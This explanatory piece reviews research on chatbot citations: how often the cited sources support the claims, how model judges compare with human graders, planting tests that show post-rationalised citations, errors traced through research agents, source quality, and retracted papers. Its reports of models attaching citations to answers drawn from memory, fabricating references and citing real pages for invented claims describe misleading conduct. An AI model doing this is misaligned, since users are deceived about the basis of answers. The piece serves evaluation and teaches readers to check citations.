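Support rates were already low in February and March 2023, when Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search chatbots (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had people grade the citations. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The first figure is lower partly because sentences without citations count as unsupported, while they don't affect the second. The products have since changed so much that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

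SourceCheckup, a project at Stanford University, applied the same idea to medical questions. Its researchers asked five models 1,200 questions and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to their article *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024). GPT-4 with web search did best, but about 30 percent of its statements had no support from any source in the same response, and nearly half of its responses included at least one such statement. The rule was lenient, because a statement passed if any source in the response backed it, even one cited for something else.

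Two of the errors are easy to overlook. GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for diagnosing gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but cited a source that found no support for that assumption. It also recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy.

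Wu and colleagues published the full study in *Nature Communications* in 2025. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises its results for seven models. Between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support.

The 2024 figures also suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some responses. If each statement had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, only 17 percent of five-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). More than half of GPT-4's responses were fully supported, so the failures must have clustered unless the responses were very short. One failed pair is therefore a good reason to check the rest of that answer more closely.

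GPT-4 with search cited sources that fully supported only 30 percent of its responses to questions based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It did better on questions based on the Mayo Clinic's patient pages and on a reference work for doctors. Forum posts often have no clear published answer, so a model may have to combine sources or go beyond them.

### Using a model as the judge

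Most of these figures depend on model judges, because people can't read tens of thousands of sources. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of model judges with human graders covered here. TREC is a long-running series of tests of search systems, organised with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Trained human graders and GPT-4o both checked answers from 45 systems, comparing each sentence with the first passage it cited.

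The people graded 6,742 pairs without seeing GPT-4o's verdict, and their grades matched GPT-4o's on 56 percent. Given how often each used each grade, the two would have agreed on about 34 percent by chance.

| Grade | Human graders | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

People rated 35 percent of the citations as unsupported, compared with 18 percent when GPT-4o rated the same citations. That gap is larger than many of the differences that studies report between chatbots.

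The human graders also made mistakes. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disputed pairs to another person, who hadn't seen the earlier grades. For the pairs from this first test, the new grader agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the original human grader 31 percent. The original graders had sometimes missed a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. At other times they had marked a claim as fully supported when the passage didn't contain it, perhaps because they already knew it was true. GPT-4o's typical errors were confusing similar terms, such as police and security specialists, overlooking the end of a sentence, and marking a sentence as partially supported when the passage only shared its theme.

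In a further 4,165 pairs on other topics, people saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Some of the increase may come from people noticing things they would otherwise have missed, and some from people simply accepting the model's grade. A checker who wants an independent opinion should read the source before looking at the model's grade.

Judges that accept a shared topic as support are a particular concern because the pages that chatbots cite are usually on topic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with real legal citations. In some, Verma kept the correct court case but changed the page number, so that the cited page no longer supported the statement. Models that missed these errors had accepted the citation because the case was on the right subject. Telling the models to check the cited page helped them catch more errors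 but also made them reject more correct citations.

A judge can also grade only the text it receives. In the PwC study, the program cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before the relevance check. The paper doesn't say whether the support check used the same cut. If it did, a figure from page 12 of a report would count as missing, and long documents would fail more often than short ones. Anyone who uses a chatbot as a judge should make sure the chatbot receives the complete document, including the tables.

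A second model is a useful check but not a fully independent one. When Thakur and colleagues had another model, Llama 3.1, grade the disputed pairs, it agreed with GPT-4o much more often than with the original human graders. Jeong's two model judges also agreed well with each other on whether a citation gave any support, with a kappa of 0.755, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed much less with a human reader who was not a medical expert. In a sample of 50 citations, the reader found 6 unsupported, while GLM-5.1 found 18 and Opus 4.7 found 11. Jeong had deliberately included many disputed cases, so these numbers can't be used as error rates. Medical experts would need to determine whether the models were too strict or the reader was too willing to accept papers on the right topic.

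SourceCheckup reports a more favourable comparison, in which GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of several doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another. But a consensus smooths out individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than any one doctor. A fairer test would measure how often each doctor agreed with the consensus of the others.

Researchers can correct for a judge's errors by calibrating it, which means having people grade a random sample of the same pairs. The sample shows how many unsupported pairs the judge catches and how many supported ones it wrongly flags. The corrected rate is then

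unsupported rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For example, if a judge flags 16 percent of pairs, catches 80 percent of the unsupported ones and wrongly flags 8 percent of the supported ones, the estimated share of unsupported pairs is (0.16 − 0.08)/(0.80 − 0.08), or 11 percent. The PwC researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it, so readers can't correct their figures this way.

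A model can best help someone checking a single answer by finding the relevant passage. The checker can ask it to copy the exact words that support the claim, search for those words in the source, and then decide on the grade. If the words aren't there, the model has invented or altered the quotation. Reading a few sources that the model approved also helps, because any errors it missed will be among them.

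### How often people cite sources wrongly

Human authors misrepresent sources too, and since the 1980s medical researchers have measured how often they do. They distinguish major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all or the claim seriously misrepresents it, from minor ones. In an early study that Baethge and Jergas describe, one article made a major error by stating that memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and citing sources that did not mention the condition. Another made a minor error by referring to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

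In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), Jergas and Baethge combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of citations had an error of this kind and 11.9 percent had a major one. Their 2025 update, which covers 46 studies and about 32,000 citations, gives lower rates of 16.9 percent for all errors and 8.0 percent for major ones.

The new estimate is lower because the researchers changed how they counted, not because authors have become more careful. Some studies report only the number of works in the reference lists, although an article may cite the same work several times. For those studies, the researchers estimated the number of citations using an average of 1.56 per work. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the original 28 studies, they got 17.0 percent, almost the same as the updated figure. They found no improvement over time.

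Error rates vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a total error rate from 5 to 46 percent. Their total also includes secondary citations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that first appeared elsewhere. Some of the original studies count these as errors even if the finding is correct.

The major error rate in medical articles is the closest human equivalent to Jeong's unsupported citations. About 8.0 percent of citations in those articles have major errors, while 10.6 or 15.9 percent of the three models' citations are unsupported, depending on the judge. The gap is smaller than one might expect from the models' worst examples, and differences between the two measurements could widen or narrow it. People graded the citations in the journal articles, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven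 studies that report it, while model judges graded the models' citations, mostly using abstracts. The journal articles had also been edited, and most had been peer reviewed.

The total rates are even harder to compare, because a minor error is usually a factual slip, while partial support also covers claims that add a detail the source doesn't mention. Graders might find many more errors in journal articles if they counted these additions as errors. A fair comparison would give the same readers a mix of human and chatbot citations without telling them which was which.

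## Asking whether the answer came from the cited source

A page can fully support a sentence without having helped produce it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model writes from passages supplied by a search.) They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the page and the page both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

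Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether taking aspirin with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of bleeding. The chatbot answers yes because this fact appeared many times in its training data. Its search has also returned a hospital leaflet with the same warning, so it cites the leaflet. The citation is correct but unfaithful, because the leaflet supports the answer but wasn't where the answer came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a case of this kind, and Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation.

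### When the difference matters

Someone who only wants to know whether the two drugs are safe together can ignore the difference. If the leaflet is sound and supports the claim, they can rely on it, however the model found it.

Whether the answer came from the cited source matters when tracing an error. If a chatbot takes a wrong dose from the leaflet it cites, correcting the leaflet should help. If the dose came from its training data, correcting the leaflet may change nothing, and the same error may appear in answers that cite other sources.

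Knowing whether the answer came from the cited source also helps in judging whether pieces of evidence are independent. If the model took its sentence from the source, the two count as one piece of evidence, so their agreement adds nothing. If the model answered from memory and then picked pages to match, it may have passed over pages that disagree, so three links after a sentence are poor evidence of what the rest of the literature found.

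### Planting the answer in another passage

A finished answer looks the same whether or not the model used the page it cites, so researchers alter what the model reads and check whether the answer or the citation changes. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a model Cohere designed to answer questions from retrieved documents. They gave it questions with five Wikipedia passages each, then copied a few words from one of its cited statements onto the end of a different passage and asked again.

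The model cited the altered passage for that statement in 12 percent of cases when the passage was chosen at random. The rate was 57 percent for passages it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. The 57 percent is how often the model cited a passage containing planted words in one version of the test, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

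Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with smaller models and added a control (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*). In one example, the model correctly says that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

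The control is a run without the planted words:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

| Passage that receives the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 3–15% | 0% |
| Taken from another question | 2–11% | 0–1% |
| Already cited for another sentence | 79–90% | 100% |

The last row shows why the control is necessary. It counts a citation anywhere in the answer, and the model already cited these passages before anyone altered them. Without the control, the figures of 79 to 90 percent would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

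Khan and Bhuyan's main results use passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. They tested the openly available model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other developers had trained from it, using about 500 questions from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Passages | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
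| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The paper summarises the base model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That matches the rates on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven, and the combined rate for all three is about one in eight.

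These rates may overestimate or underestimate unfaithful citation. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. The prompt also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model could not cite both passages. But the test misses a model that answers from memory and keeps citing the same correct page. The test is better evidence that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage than of how often this happens in ordinary use.

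The three agents had been trained to search using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results, here mainly correct final answers. This training did not make their citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the base model by no more than chance could explain. R-Search did slightly worse on all four datasets, but only the 3-percentage-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because the rewards did not depend on which passage the agent cited.

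The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it would probably have missed a fall from 14 to 11 percent. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. The agents might cite differently when they choose what to read.

### Changing the fact or removing the page

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the model the question again. If the model gave the false number, they concluded that it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, that it had used its memory.

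Across six small, openly available models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the classifiable answers came from memory. Among the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory still had a citation, a rate similar to that for answers from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore did not indicate whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

The rate depends on how implausible the false year is. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5 percent when the year was off by 2 to 5 years and 17.6 percent when it was off by 120 to 200. A model that rejects an absurd date may still rely on the unaltered page. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the rates.

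An automatic support checker could not tell the two kinds of answer apart. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing pages that agree with what they have already written. That explanation fits ordinary use but not this test, because no passage still contained the remembered year. A person comparing the years would have caught the mismatch. But when a page and the model's memory agree, even careful reading can't show which one the model used.

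Removing a page is a weaker test. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes each source in turn to see whether the answer or its citations change. But the answer can stay the same even if the model had used the missing page, because another page may contain the same fact or the model may have learned it in training. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, removing single passages scored 0.54 to 0.67 at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers based on the model's memory. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

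van Dort and Heuss looked inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They swapped parts of its internal activity between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. Such matching could explain why four planted words can attract a citation, but the main experiments used simple questions with one-fact answers.

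### Tracing a faulty sentence through a research agent

In a deep research agent, the model that writes the report may never see the original pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three openly available systems in which several agents pass text to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner outlines the report, searchers summarise pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final text.

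Their method works backwards from a sentence in the report that its citations do not support:

1. Compare the sentence with everything the agent that wrote it had received.
2. If that agent introduced an error, stop and assign the error to it.
3. Otherwise, find the earlier text that supports the sentence and repeat the check on the agent that wrote that text.

An agent can introduce an error in four ways. It can add content that its inputs do not support, rely on an input that had no citation, leave out citations altogether, or give too few to cover the sentence.

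In one case, a searcher's summary stated that a US Space Force office would share its tracking data with NASA and others, although this claim was in none of the retrieved pages. A researcher repeated the claim and attached the pages' addresses. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's note accurately, so the report cited real articles for a commitment that appears in none of them.

Most errors, however, arose at the orchestrator.

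| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors assigned to the orchestrator | Errors that were unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8 percent of the sentences sampled from their notes, compared with 30.9 percent for the orchestrator. Many of the researchers' mistakes may never have reached a report. The method is also biased towards attributing errors to the orchestrator, because it checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method records only the orchestrator's error.

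The method relies on a model judge, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 76 percent of 50 sentences. The method also tracks the text that supports a sentence, which may not be the text the orchestrator used.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes in AI-Q. One was to tell the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The other was to give it extracts from the pages instead of the researchers' notes. Each raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5 percent to nearly 70, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

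### Adding citations afterwards

Wallat and colleagues call citations that a system adds after writing the answer "unfaithful to the model by design". *C²-Cite* (2026) describes an exception, in which software uses the model's internal signals to trace an existing answer to its sources.

Yet adding citations after an answer is written can produce better-supported answers than citing sources during writing. Saxena and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets, using the same model for nearly all the methods. Human reviewers found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78 percent of answers with citations added afterwards and 69 percent of answers with citations added during writing. They found false citations in 37 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second.

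The automatic scores varied more. On ALCE, a set of general questions, the best-developed method for adding citations afterwards included 75 percent of the expected sources, compared with 37 percent for its counterpart that cited while writing. On FEVER, a fact-checking set, citing while writing scored 94 percent for correctness but only 27 percent for coverage, while adding citations afterwards scored about 75 percent on both. The FEVER figures need caution because the paper defines correctness as a combination of precision and recall, and defines recall and coverage almost identically. If recall and coverage were the same measure, a coverage of 27 percent would limit correctness to about 43 percent, well below the reported 94 percent.

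Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is generated for most high-stakes uses. That is reasonable advice for readers who need sources that support the answer, but the study did not test whether the sources influenced the answers.

Gemini's double-check feature worked in a similar way when Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it for *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*. They collected 231 answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash in June 2024, when it gave no sources for its answers. Users could instead ask Google Search to look for similar content. Green highlighting meant that Google Search had found similar content and provided a link, but the linked page was not necessarily the original source. Orange meant that it had found content that probably differed from the answer, or nothing relevant.

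The researchers could check about half of the highlighted passages against fact sheets from a specialist centre. Among those, 981 of the 985 green passages and all 185 orange ones were true. The links gave users a place to check claims, but the colours did not separate true statements from false ones.

### What a user can check

A log of searches and opened pages can rule some sources out, provided it is complete.

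| What the log shows | What follows |
|---|---|
| The page never appeared | The model did not read it for this answer |
| The page appeared in the results, but the model did not open it | The model had only what the search returned, often a title and summary |
| The model opened the page | The model could have used it |

A list of sources is not a log of the pages the model read. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), who run a company that sells measurements of how often AI services cite a website, examined the lists that came with answers captured in July 2026. In their captured responses from Perplexity and Gemini, every listed source was also cited, so the lists did not show any pages that the model had read but not cited. For ChatGPT, only 5 of 604 cited addresses appeared in the search results available in the captured data. *Understanding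 ChatGPT Citations* (2026) obtained fuller records by collecting the data that ChatGPT's website sent to the researchers' own browser sessions, which few users would do.

An answer may draw on pages it doesn't cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* analysed conversations donated by users and answers collected through the companies' developer interfaces. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15 percent had no support from any page the researchers could check. These figures don't establish whether a chatbot took a claim from the page that supports it.

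Users can run a small version of the intervention test on their own documents, but not on somebody else's web page. They can change a figure in the text, paste the edited text into a new conversation and ask the same question. If the answer still gives the old figure, that figure probably came from memory.

Asking the same question with search off shows whether the model can answer from memory, but not whether it did so the first time. In Abbas and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B could supply 220 of the facts without any passages, but when given altered passages, it followed them for 191 of those facts.

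## Judging what kind of evidence is cited

A source can exist, have a working link and support the sentence that cites it, and still be poor evidence. For example, a supplement shop's blog may fully support a claim that the shop's vitamins prevent colds. The last of the six questions, about the kind of evidence, can be split into five smaller ones.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Is it peer-reviewed? | The article's own page, for its type and the dates when the journal received and accepted it |
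| Is it the original work, a copy or a summary? | The byline, any note of earlier publication, and the links or reference list |
| What was the study design? | The methods section, or the publication type on PubMed |
| Is it current? | For a guideline, the issuing body's site; for a review, the date of its literature search |
| Has it been corrected or retracted? | PubMed, the publisher's page and the Retraction Watch Database |

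A retraction is a journal's withdrawal of an article it has already published, usually because of serious errors or misconduct.

A source can appear in a journal without being peer-reviewed, as the letter about coffee and sleep did. A DOI doesn't prove peer review either, because a preprint, which is a manuscript posted before review, can have one and look like a finished article. But a government report may have had several outside reviewers without anyone calling it peer-reviewed.

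### Matching the source to the claim

A checker who accepts only journal articles will reject many good citations. For a chatbot's claim about the age at which a country starts inviting women for breast screening, the health ministry's page is the best source, because the ministry sets the age. A journal article may give an outdated age. For advice on treatment, a clinical guideline is usually better than a single trial, because the panel that wrote it has compared many trials and weighed the benefits against the harms.

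A peer-reviewed paper can also be weak evidence for a particular claim. A careful experiment on mice may pass peer review, but it doesn't show that a supplement helps people.

| Claim | Suitable source | Weaker source, even if peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| A drug lowers the risk of stroke | A systematic review of randomised trials | An experiment on mice |
| A drug can cause a rare rash | Well-documented case reports | A small trial in which nobody had a rash |
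| Doctors should offer the drug to people over 65 | A current national guideline | One trial in people aged 50 to 60 |
| A court has limited a landlord's right to evict | The judgment | An article written before the judgment |

A systematic review searches for all the studies on a question by a stated method, while a case report describes one patient or a few. Case reports rank low in most hierarchies of medical evidence, but they can be the best source for a rare side effect. If a rash affects one person in 5,000, a trial that gives the drug to 200 people has only about a 4 percent chance of including anyone who gets it.

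A source's prestige is therefore a rough guide to the strength of its evidence. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined the 615 sources that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited for 100 consumer health questions. More than 75 percent came from "established institutional sources", which include the Mayo Clinic, Britain's National Health Service, PubMed and Wikipedia. But volunteers write Wikipedia, and PubMed lists letters and mouse studies alongside large trials. The figure suggests that most links led to well-known sites, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence was.

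### What chatbots tend to cite

The kinds of sources that chatbots cite depend on the field. *Better than a Google Search?* (Erica Friesen and Angélique Roy, September 2025) compared ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Perplexity on 30 prompts based on professional skills in law, health sciences, and library and information science. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Library Learning Space (2025) and the blog post *AI, Students, Studies, and Pizza* (2025), Perplexity and DeepSeek cited more sources and Copilot fewer. Health questions produced more scholarly sources, while law questions were more likely to produce blogs and professional websites.

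The chatbots rarely retrieved paywalled works, case law or systematic reviews. The lack of case law is a serious gap for legal questions, where the judgment itself is the primary source. A law firm's blog may explain a ruling well and is useful for finding the name of the case, but the reader has to trust the firm's account. In health, a scholarly link may lead to a single small study even though a systematic review exists. A checker can search PubMed for the topic and filter for systematic reviews.

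If the best source is behind a paywall, PubMed Central or a university repository may have a free copy. The checker should note which version that copy is, because an author's manuscript can differ from the published article.

Asking for academic sources helps only up to a point, as Reddit's 18 percent share of GPT-5.1's links showed.

Chatbots can also cite different numbers of references for the same questions. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, Hajjo, Sabbah and Bardaweel (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3 and ChatGPT-4.0 ten common questions six times each. Across 60 answers per chatbot, DeepSeek-V3 gave 268 different references and ChatGPT-4.0 gave 45. The paper doesn't report when the chatbots were tested or whether web search was on.

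DeepSeek more often cited recent oncology studies and systematic reviews, though some of its references had incomplete details or links that didn't open. ChatGPT mostly cited large American medical organisations and pages for patients. The three researchers rated each reference, counting journal articles, guidelines and official bodies as reliable, and commercial health media, foundation blogs and unverifiable material as unreliable. By majority vote, they rated 82 percent of DeepSeek's references and 64 percent of ChatGPT's as reliable.

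Those percentages mean that DeepSeek gave more references of both kinds, with about 220 reliable and 48 unreliable, compared with about 29 and 16 from ChatGPT. The ratings cover the type of source, not whether it supported the answer. For a question about how to prepare for a mammogram, a patient page might be a better source than an oncology study. Looking up DeepSeek's journal references is especially important, because DeepSeek-V3 has often fabricated references in other tests.

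Hajjo and colleagues report that all three raters disagreed with one another on one reference in each set, which is impossible with only two labels. One rater may have left a score blank.

The number of references is a poor measure of quality. *Sources of Truth* (2026) collected 1,140 answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI Overview. In English, ChatGPT averaged 32 citations per answer, compared with 13 for Google and 10 for Perplexity, but the median was between 10 and 12 for all three. A few very long lists raised ChatGPT's average, and the ten longest were all in answers about medication or treatment guidelines. Across all languages, 14.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers had no citations.

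Citing sources often doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited a link in 84.7 percent of its answers, the lowest share of six models, but ranked third for accuracy. GPT-5 ranked second for how often it cited links and fifth for accuracy. Six models are too few to rule out a connection between citation frequency and accuracy.

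### When the prompt shapes the evidence

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted references by type in *Utility of large language models as information tools for nursing care*, a study of gout care. They put 15 questions in Chinese to DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4.0 on 20 August 2025 and report that browsing was on for both. But they also say they used "Browse with Bing", which was a feature of the ChatGPT website, while accessing ChatGPT through OpenAI's developer interface, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT really searched.

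DeepSeek gave 25 papers, of which 4 contained false information. The percentages below use the other 21.

| Type of source | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatGPT-4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 8 (38.1%) | 11 (47.8%) |
| Original research | 4 (19.0%) | 6 (26.1%) |
| Systematic reviews and meta-analyses | 3 (14.3%) | 3 (13.0%) |
| Case reports | 3 (14.3%) | 0 |
| Social media | 2 (9.5%) | 1 (4.3%) |
| Monographs, by subtraction | 1 (4.8%) | 2 (8.7%) |
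| Total | 21 | 23 |

Leaving out the four faulty papers makes DeepSeek's evidence look better. Guidelines would make up 32 percent of the total if all 25 papers were included. The paper is also inconsistent about what was wrong with the four, describing false information in the results section but invalid links in the abstract. This affects the count, because a real guideline with an invalid link should still be included.

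The prompt probably explains much of the preference for guidelines, because it included an instruction for both models to align their answers with current guidelines and named two as examples. One example, a joint American and European gout guideline from 2021, seems to be a mistake, since the two bodies had issued separate guidelines in 2020 and 2016. A user who asks only "what should I eat if I have gout?" may get a very different mix of sources.

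DeepSeek's references were newer, averaging 3.6 years old compared with 5.4 for ChatGPT's. A source is current if nothing has replaced it, so newer references aren't always better. A 2020 guideline may still be in force, while a 2025 case report may add little.

### Copies instead of originals

A chatbot may cite a copy of a work even when the original is easy to find. The best-known test covers only news. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran that February. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, original publisher, date and URL, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original in the first three results.

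The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 percent of the queries, and DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Even when a tool identified the right article, it sometimes linked to a copy. Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated copies, republished with permission, for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, and the free version of Perplexity linked to an unofficial copy for one. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler.

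CJR presents these copies as examples and doesn't give an overall rate. The researchers ran each query only once, and the products have changed since. The chatbots were asked to identify an article from an excerpt, which differs from answering a question about the news, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

A syndicated copy usually has the same words as the original, so it can support a claim equally well. But it may lack later corrections, and readers may think the republisher did the reporting. Copies can also make evidence look stronger than it is, because links to three sites that republished the same agency story amount to only one source.

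### From a news page to the trial

Summaries are riskier than copies because somebody has rewritten the findings. In this example, the chatbot's answer and the news page are invented, but the trial behind them is real. The chatbot states that a Mediterranean diet prevents 30 percent of heart attacks and cites a news page from February 2013.

The page attributes the finding to a Spanish trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* but doesn't link to it. A PubMed search for "Mediterranean diet", limited to that journal and year, finds "Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet" by Estruch and colleagues. The PubMed record has a retraction notice and links to a new version from 2018.

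| Version | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | The diet prevents 30 percent of heart attacks |
| News page, 2013 | The diet cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 30 percent in people at high risk |
| Original article, 2013 | In people at high risk, the diet with added olive oil or nuts reduced these events, taken together |
| New version, 2018 | These events were less common among people assigned to the diet than among those advised to eat less fat |

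The chatbot's sentence leaves out the high-risk group and applies a combined result to heart attacks alone. In the 2013 article, stroke was the only one of the three outcomes to show a statistically significant reduction on its own. The news page omits the added olive oil and nuts, which the researchers supplied free.

The journal retracted the 2013 article because the researchers found that they had not assigned everyone at random. For instance, they had put some people on the same diet as another member of their household. The new analysis produced similar estimates, but the researchers replaced the causal word "reduced" with a more cautious comparison. A corrected claim would be that, in people at high cardiovascular risk, these events were about 30 percent less common among those assigned to the Mediterranean diet with olive oil or nuts. The claim should cite the 2018 version.

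A checker who had stopped at the news page could have corrected the claim about heart attacks but would have missed the retraction.

### Retracted papers cited without warning

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues also used the 2013 diet article in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, which tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. Their test papers were the ten most-cited retracted papers and the five most recent retractions as of 23 May 2025. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why.

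| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct, of 15 | Papers included in overviews or lists without warning, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are sold for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases that don't regularly add new retraction notices.

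The last column is easy to misread because a tool that never mentions a paper also never cites it without a warning. Copilot's low number may mean only that it named fewer articles. The scoring was also strict, since a tool got no credit for calling a retracted paper "heavily criticized." A retraction followed by a corrected version, as with the diet trial, is less serious than one for fabricated data, but both count the same in the test.

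*MIT Technology Review* ran a similar test in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and cited only five of the papers in a later test. This supports the explanation that outdated databases cause much of the problem.

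Searching the open web can help a tool detect a retraction that made news. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay asked several tools about a well-publicised 2020 paper on mentorship in science. The deep research modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity flagged the retraction, while scite, SciSpace and Undermind summarised the paper without mentioning it. The result may not hold for an obscure paper whose retraction nobody wrote about.

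In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into a question, such as which study had found that a certain treatment might help against a brain tumour. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and gave a warning in about 47. Grok 3 used one in 69 answers and gave a warning in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, without a warning, but it mostly invented references instead.

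The questions pointed to the retracted papers, so finding them was a success. The failures were the roughly 27 answers from ChatGPT and 37 from Grok that gave no warning. These numbers don't measure how often retracted papers appear in answers to ordinary questions.

A later paper's summary of this study shows why it is worth finding the original. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok "used 84 of 93" retracted articles. The figure is correct only if it counts the articles that at least one of the three models used. ChatGPT and Grok had 59 in common, so the total is 74 + 69 − 59 = 84. A reader could easily think that DeepSeek also used 84, or that none of the answers included a warning.

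*Dead Science Walking* also proposes a score for research systems:

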